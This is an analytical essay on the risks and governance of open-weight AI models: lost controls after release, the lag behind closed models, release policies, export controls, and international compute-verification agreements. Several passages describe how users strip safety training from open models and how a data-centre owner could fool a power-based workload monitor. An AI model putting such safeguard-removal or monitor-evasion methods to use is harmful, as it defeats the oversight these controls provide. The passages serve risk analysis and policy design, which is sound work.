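*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, adaptation and use on people's own hardware, no way to withdraw existing copies and, by default, no way to monitor or moderate use.

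Suppose a developer learns, a week after launch, that a criminal group is using its model to write ransomware. If the model is closed, the developer has several options, most of which Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list in their argument against publishing the most capable models' weights. If the weights are public, it loses each of them for every copy that somebody has downloaded:

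- Monitoring. The developer of a closed model can search its records for similar requests. A group that runs the model on its own machines sends the developer nothing to search.
- Rate limits. A company that serves a model can cap how much each customer uses it. With a downloaded copy the only cap is the user's hardware.
- Withdrawal of access. The company can close the group's accounts. For an open model it can ask the websites that offer the weights to take them down, which stops some new downloads but does nothing about existing copies.
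- Updates. The company can improve its safeguards overnight for every user of a closed model. It can publish a safer version of an open one too, but the criminals have no reason to switch.
- Discontinuation. Recall, the last resort for a closed model, is not available for an open one.

The safeguards that developers build into a model's weights do little to contain it after release, because users can remove them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could modify every one to bypass its protections. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute.

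Some companies let customers adapt a closed model through its interface, and researchers have used that access to remove safeguards too. But the company can detect the attempt and end the customer's access.

Toh and Jain also conclude that a model that passed its pre-release evaluation may have modified versions that would have failed. Users retrain the released model, merge it with others or connect it to software tools, and nobody has to test the results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes a warning that the machine learning professor David Krueger gave to Canada's House of Commons. Tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, he said, but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a problem for any developer, and a much bigger one if the release cannot be reversed.

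This part of the case is about as well supported as any claim in the debate, and supporters of open weights mostly accept it. They dispute how much harm follows. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found existing research too weak to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, though in some cases it looked low. But they wrote in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and low marginal risk then is not good evidence about the models of late 2026.

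### Spread without publication

Suppose every developer of a frontier model decided to keep its weights private. The capability could still spread by independent development, theft or distillation.

Different companies can develop similar AI capabilities independently, which is the AI version of rediscovery. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had ever measured, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If either company had held its model back, the other's would still have existed.

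Each additional developer also makes a release more likely, since it takes only one. Suppose ten companies each have a model with a dangerous capability, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing the weights within a year. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one release is about 65%. With three companies, it would be about 27%. The 10% is made up, but the calculation shows why it is not enough for most developers to be careful.

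A thief needs to copy the file containing a model's weights only once. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely theft is, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. Meta's first LLaMA model shows how little a partial restriction can achieve. In 2023 Meta tried to limit the weights to approved researchers, but people were soon sharing them over peer-to-peer networks, which have no central site that could take the file down.

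Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the strong model's weights and may need only to be a paying customer. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its own open-weight model, Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

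Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on the hardest hacking tests, which is some indirect evidence about what distillation can copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Claude's answers would explain this pattern, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking and Moonshot would have had few such answers to train on. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less work into hacking than into programming, so it is weak evidence of distillation. If the distillation explanation is right, a developer that blocks a dangerous ability for its customers also makes that ability harder to copy, which would be a partial exception to the claim that everything spreads.

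### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It then averaged these lags. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

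Epoch counts a statistical near-tie as catching up, which is fairly generous to open models. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also says its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

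Open models can lag much further behind on private tests than on public ones. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The Chinese developer's own results had put the lag at about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies, where open models may perform worse than they should.

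In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. AISI warned that its results apply only to hacking and don't predict whether open models will match the jumps of April 2026.

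An early test of that came within weeks, when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. One test simulated a 32-step break-in at a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models got to step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11. In another test, of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

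Despite this wide gap, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Still, an ability that only a few closed models had demonstrated was about to become available for download, at least to some degree.

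Later estimates don't settle whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the autumn, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch's index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware had reported a forecast that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months, as American companies made distillation harder and the US government tightened export controls.

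These estimates range from about three months to about eight. They use different tests and different definitions of catching up, so averaging them would not mean much. The claim that capabilities spread holds almost equally well anywhere in that range, but the difference matters a great deal to people who have to repair their software before others catch up.

### How falling costs let more developers catch up

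Reproducing a capability also takes less compute as developers find better training methods. Suppose that training a model with some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that this requirement falls threefold a year. After *t* years it is 10^26 / 3^*t* FLOP, which reaches a tenth of the original amount after about 2.1 years and a hundredth after about 4.2. If the requirement falls sixfold a year instead, it reaches a tenth after about 1.3 years and a hundredth after about 2.6.

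A training run that costs $100 million at first would cost $1 million after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, even if chips got no cheaper. Far more organisations can spend $1 million than $100 million. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute would also miss more and more models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The compute needed to train the model in this example would fall to that threshold after 2.1 years at the slower rate, or 1.3 years at the faster one.

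The true rate is very uncertain, as a rough check against Epoch's list of models shows. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored somewhat higher with about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell nearly threefold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and GLM-4.7 passed its score ten months later with 4.4 × 10^24, which implies a fall of more than elevenfold a year.

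Neither pair gives a reliable rate. Outsiders have to estimate the compute for closed models, and the scores have wide margins of error. A company that optimises for public benchmarks will seem more efficient than it is. If a developer used distillation, the calculation also leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model whose answers it learned from. The rate may well differ between capabilities, so one measured on general benchmarks may not hold for designing pathogens, for example. But even if the compute needed only halved each year, it would fall to a tenth in 3.3 years. The uncertainty is mostly about when more developers can afford to catch up.

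### Stronger models and the hardware to run them

All of this applies to copies of a model that already exists and, after a delay, to other models of equal capability. It does not apply to a stronger model that nobody has built yet, because there are no weights to copy or steal and no outputs to distil.

The estimates of the lag also describe developers who had a leader to follow. They could see which methods worked and, if the allegations are true, train on the leader's answers. If the leaders stopped, the followers would probably reach the same level within a year or so, but the estimates don't show how quickly they would get beyond it. They would have to bear the expense of being first, and falling training costs would help them less, because the calculation above covers the cost of reaching a fixed capability, not a new one.

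Bostrom, whose argument is the starting point for this case, still thinks it can make sense to avoid particularly dangerous lines of research, though he thinks giving up technological development in general is hopeless and would be a catastrophe in itself. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, he writes, it can still matter when they do. Ideally a protective technology arrives before the destructive one it protects against, and if it can't, a shorter gap is better. Suleyman's hope of slowing the wave for a time is consistent with this.

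The case also leaves open who can run a large model once they have it. Kimi K3 is too big to realistically run on one's own machines, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Most people who want to use such a model therefore have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts it. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated break-in cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested against. But somebody has to be willing to rent out the machines, and a host knows which model it is running even when the developer does not.

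## Controls that remain at the point of release and afterwards

Several parties still have some control over an open-weight model after its release. A company that rents out computers, for example, can refuse to run it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning the scarce inputs or small groups of suppliers that a technology depends on. Roughly the same is true of other controls. Each reaches some people and misses others, so its value depends on whom it would stop and for how long.

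### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

The earliest control is to filter the training data before the weights exist. Developers can, for instance, remove papers on how to make a virus spread more easily, so that the model never learns what they contain. Users can remove a model's refusals with a little retraining, but adding knowledge that the model never had is much harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models whose developers added safeguards later. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

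Removing knowledge after training works less well. Researchers have defeated some of the best methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that these methods mostly hide the knowledge.

Filtering training data is unusual in that it affects everyone who gets the weights, including thieves. But a user can give a filtered model the missing papers to read while it works, and a well-funded group can train it further on them. Nobody knows exactly which texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. A developer that filtered out this skill would have a worse programming model to offer. Filtering also offers no protection against models whose developers choose not to do it.

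### Deciding whether to publish

After training a model, a developer can test it and decide whether the weights are safe to publish. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for this decision jointly for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI. Z.AI develops the open-weight GLM models, so it would have to follow the framework itself.

The framework starts from red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and yellow lines, which are early warnings of them. It takes both from an earlier framework for frontier models in general. For open weights it sets the bar at a lower level of capability, after considering four things:

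- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and under what oversight. Anyone can run published weights anywhere.
- Threat source: who might misuse it. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result, so people with no skill can misuse it too.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do after a determined and well-equipped group has retrained it for harm, which may be much more than it does as released.
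- Societal resilience: how much harm a society can withstand. This depends on things like whether DNA suppliers check their orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. It then falls into a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

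Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" rather than giving a formula, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could persuade itself that its model belonged in the green zone. They also write of the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared of them.

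Another drawback of comparing a model with what is already available is that each release may add little enough risk to look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically. They leave out the risk that AI escapes human control, because they find no substantial evidence that open weights increase it.

This kind of assessment binds only the companies that adopt it. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The European Union goes furthest towards common rules. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The code also covers open models, and it concentrates on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.

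### Staged and delayed release

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it gradually. In August 2026 Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group through its own service. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. OpenAI also released GPT-2 gradually in 2019, publishing the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights, and DeepSeek published R1's on the day it announced the model.

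These delays give defenders time, but they also keep the model from most defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model to work out when withholding helps. It compares four policies:

1. Controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights private.
2. A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model some time before everyone else.
3. Immediate publication with safeguards that a skilled user could remove.
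4. Immediate publication with minimal safeguards.

If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library has fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

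Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant rate of λ per year, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model adds an amount *q* to the capability of anyone who has it, then publishing it immediately instead of withholding it raises a group's expected capability at time *t* by

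*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

After one year, publication adds about 0.39*q* for the sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders. It adds less for the attackers because they would more often have found a substitute anyway. In general, if the model is equally useful to both groups and the attackers find substitutes faster, withholding it holds the defenders back more.

That is a good argument against withholding a model only to keep it from foreign intelligence services. It is weaker when the concern is criminals with few resources. They find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the whole of *q*, more than either of the other groups gains. Attackers can also gain more than defenders when a model is much better for attack than for defence. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers,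 publication adds 0.68 to the attackers' capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'.

To rank the policies, Commey adds more variables, including the harm from opportunistic misuse, the share of it that safeguards deter, and the trouble safeguards cause legitimate users. Others are the number of defenders each policy reaches, how much those defenders help one another, the everyday benefits of access, and a one-off penalty because nobody can recall the weights. With the illustrative values, the defender-first window ranks first and safeguarded publication is a close second.

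Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Safeguarded publication was best in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These figures depend on which values one considers plausible, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32% with a wider range of values and fell to 8% with a narrower one. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

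The model does not settle the main disagreement, because the harm from a catastrophe is one of its inputs. Someone who thinks a single misuse of published weights could kill millions would enter a very high value for irreversible harm, and controlled access could then be the better option however quickly attackers found substitutes. Someone who expects ordinary cybercrime would enter a low value. Commey also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute and how many attackers depend on a public release. The published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones do not measure either of these.

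The model is more immediately useful for judging a defender-first window. Such a window gives a real head start only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. A three-month window then succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%, but no window, however long, does better than 72%. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers only three months, even an unlimited window would succeed just one time in nine. A longer delay is therefore a poor substitute for faster repairs, and Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches.

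A staged release restricts only the developer and the people it gives access to, so a rival with a similar model can still release it to everyone. The restriction ends permanently once the weights are published or leaked.

### Hosting platforms and cloud providers

After a model is published, the companies that host or run it have more control over it than its developer. Sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can remove a model or ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, but they have no control over copies that have already been downloaded. Modified versions that people upload do not reliably keep the original's terms of use.

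Companies that run models can do more, at least with the largest models. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them takes at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A working system needs more because the chips also have to store the text they are processing, and Moonshot recommends at least 64.

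Few people own that many, so a criminal group would probably have to use a hosting company, which could check its identity, watch for signs of an attack and close its account.

This control gets weaker as models get smaller. At four bits per parameter, one 80-gigabyte chip can hold at most 160 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 17.5 times that many. If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that fits on one chip would match Kimi K3 after about four years. If the number halved every six months, it would take about two years. Both rates are hypothetical, but small models can already be quite useful. In 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models. The larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has.

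Hosting controls already don't reach anyone with a data centre, including most sizeable governments, or anyone who finds a less careful host abroad. Users can also get around them by keeping the weights in cheaper, slower memory and waiting longer for answers. For now, these controls would mostly stop people with modest resources. In Commey's model, those people gain most from publication, so hosting controls complement open weights better than one might expect.

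American politicians have considered blunter measures, including making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Such measures would affect a great many harmless users. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Checking customers' identities would leave most harmless users unaffected.

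### Export controls

The US government has tried export controls on AI models twice. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls.

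On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions.

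The letter ended access to two closed models worldwide within hours. A similar letter to Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3, because people all over the world have copies. An export control on model weights would have to take effect before they were published, by requiring developers to check who was downloading them. Just Security objects that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

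Khawam's point about chokepoints therefore matters because export controls work better on things that are hard to copy, such as chips. Commey notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. They constrain only companies that still need large numbers of advanced chips. The United States also loosened the controls somewhat in January 2026, when it began reviewing exports to China of some advanced chips, up to the class of Nvidia's H200, case by case. Previously, it refused them by default.

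China's export controls could matter more, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and of models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Press accounts differ on whether these limits apply only to models trained on "important data", a broad category in Chinese law.

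China's commerce ministry said it was worried about non-state actors using the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Many AI-risk writers have similar fears, but China also has commercial and strategic reasons to control what its companies export.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. It would also still let people abroad use certain Chinese AI services online. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a requirement that exporters of the listed technologies register before they export anything took effect immediately, even though the ministries are still considering comments on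 the draft.

A Chinese licence would apply before a model's first download, when it can still make a difference. Officials could hold back many of the strongest open-weight releases if they examined each model carefully, and the leading American companies already keep most of their best weights private. If officials approved every application automatically, China would gain a useful register of releases but little additional control over them.

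### Licensing, free speech and liability

In the United States, a law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

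The closest precedent involves an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share it, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. According to Lawfare, he sued, and a district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech. The restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning the government had stopped speech before it happened.

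People write source code and can read it, whereas a training program produces weights, which nobody can read in the ordinary sense. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against sharing dangerous weights would therefore regulate what the weights do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity with a clear claim to the strongest constitutional protection. The first argument seems stronger for a narrow law about models that have shown a specific dangerous ability in tests. It would be much weaker for a law covering every model above a certain size, since most of those might be harmless.

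Vagle's approach would let legislators act without waiting for the courts to settle this. In American law, the usual safeguards for licensing speech are clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a system because the Commerce Department did not publish it, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any such law would bind only developers within reach of American courts.

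Developers can also attach conditions to their weights through a private licence, but these conditions are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Liability takes effect later, by making a developer or host pay for the harm a model does, though it could still influence the decision to publish. Commey points out that a company may profit from an open release, for instance by winning users from a competitor, while strangers suffer the harm from misuse. A company that expected to pay for that harm would be more careful. But it is not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm. EU rules make a person who changes a model significantly its new "provider", with a provider's duties, which is reasonable for a company but will do little to deter an anonymous criminal. Liability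 also works only for harms that a company could afford to pay for, which excludes a pandemic.

### The case for open weights

All these controls have drawbacks, including some for safety. Researchers often need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and outside auditors can test a developer's claims more thoroughly if they have the weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt one that its developer never tuned for their language.

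The best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, which used an open-weight model after closed ones refused. The team analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and running it on the company's own machines also kept the evidence in-house. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve.

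Other arrangements might have worked too. Commey suggests that developers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders, or that a responder could hold a private copy of a model without the model having to be public. Either would require somebody to approve the responders in advance. That is feasible for power companies and national cybersecurity agencies, but it would probably leave out many small organisations and volunteers.

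Open weights also protect users from being cut off by the developer or its government. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would damage the economies that build on American AI and the American companies themselves. Nobody can remotely turn off a model that has been downloaded, which gives a French hospital a reason to choose one but also means that nobody can recall the copies criminals have.

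Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed an industry letter warning the United States against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic favours rules that require stronger tests, safeguards and security as models cross defined capability thresholds. Both positions suit the companies that hold them, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These commercial interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they don't make either argument wrong.

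The letter and a capability threshold are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because the letter opposes broad restrictions and a threshold can be narrow. A rule for models near the frontier would exempt almost all of the more than 200,000 text-generating models that Hugging Face hosted by July 2025. The few models it would cover are the difficult cases, because the next company to investigate a break-in may need one of them.

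## Agreements to slow or stop development before the capability exists

Controls on release protect people only while every developer of a dangerous model keeps its weights private and safe from theft. People who doubt that this can last conclude that nobody should train such a model yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, make a detailed case for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a draft agreement.

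Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A government that waits for proof of danger may get it only when the dangerous model already exists. It then has to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones. If the model is good at AI research, people can also use it to find methods that make up for having fewer chips. While the government waits, more chips reach more places, which makes them harder to track down.

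Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences could make up for a late start. Biological attacks may be too cheap and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, AI will probably be able to attack systems for a while before anyone repairs them.

This is a good argument for acting early if one is going to act at all, but it doesn't show how much to give up. The authors base that on the chance of extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. The argument has also become dated. In August 2025, existing models didn't clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so controlling training was enough. By September 2026, some supporters of a pause worried that GPT-6 would drastically speed up AI research. If it did, an agreement would also have to control how people use existing models.

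A halt in one country would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### The MIRI draft and Plan A

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. The main limits are these:

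- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
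- Governments must restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

The first limit is about a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in 2024. People could go on using V3 and other existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, and the weights of many are public. The separate limit on further training exists because governments can't recall those weights but could prevent large improvements to them.

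The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They think this could take decades. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead.

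*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, presents the group's Plan A as a scenario that is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040.

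Both plans depend on the same two governments, and both restrict research into more powerful algorithms. They differ most in how they end. Plan A leads to superintelligence after a ten-year delay, whereas the MIRI draft prohibits it until certain conditions hold, however long that takes. Governments might find a decade easier to accept than an indefinite halt. But if alignment took twenty years, a government that had planned on ten would be under great pressure to go ahead anyway.

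Plan A also keeps the chip industry running. One argument for this is that a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage, presumably because the declared projects would have far more. If the world had dismantled its chip factories, that many chips might be decisive. The MIRI draft also allows chip production, but the Executive Council could limit how many chips companies make each year.

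### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to locate every group of chips above the limit and move it into a declared facility. Officials could use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. They would not find every chip this way, since smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

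New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each AI chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. The owner would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving it.

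Next, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can largely confine a data centre to running existing models. Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare each job, then rerun some to see whether the results match.

Power use can also help reveal prohibited training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training models or running them. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. The method can fail badly if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording that is supposed to show permitted work, because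 the program then learns to treat training as normal and doesn't flag it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) admit that many of the ideal technical tools aren't feasible yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would start with continuous access to the chips. If they still could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to turn the chips off.

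To enforce the cap on training, inspectors need to know how many chips are used, how fast they are and how long they run. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would hand over its code and an estimate of the total compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

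The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. That seems like a serious flaw, since these two countries are the most able to run a large secret project.

Members would normally respond to a breach first with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member with credible evidence could act without the approval of the Council, which would review the action afterwards. A veto on inspections could therefore leave a suspicious government to choose between doing nothing,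 imposing sanctions and using force. The threat of force is believable against a small country, but much less so against China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons.

### The size at which a hidden data centre escapes notice

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. The first two look manageable even if the agreement covers quite small facilities, because inspectors know about those chips and can watch each one. Hidden chips become much harder to find as facilities get smaller.

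The table below combines their account of what reveals a facility with the training times in the MIRI draft. The times assume that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
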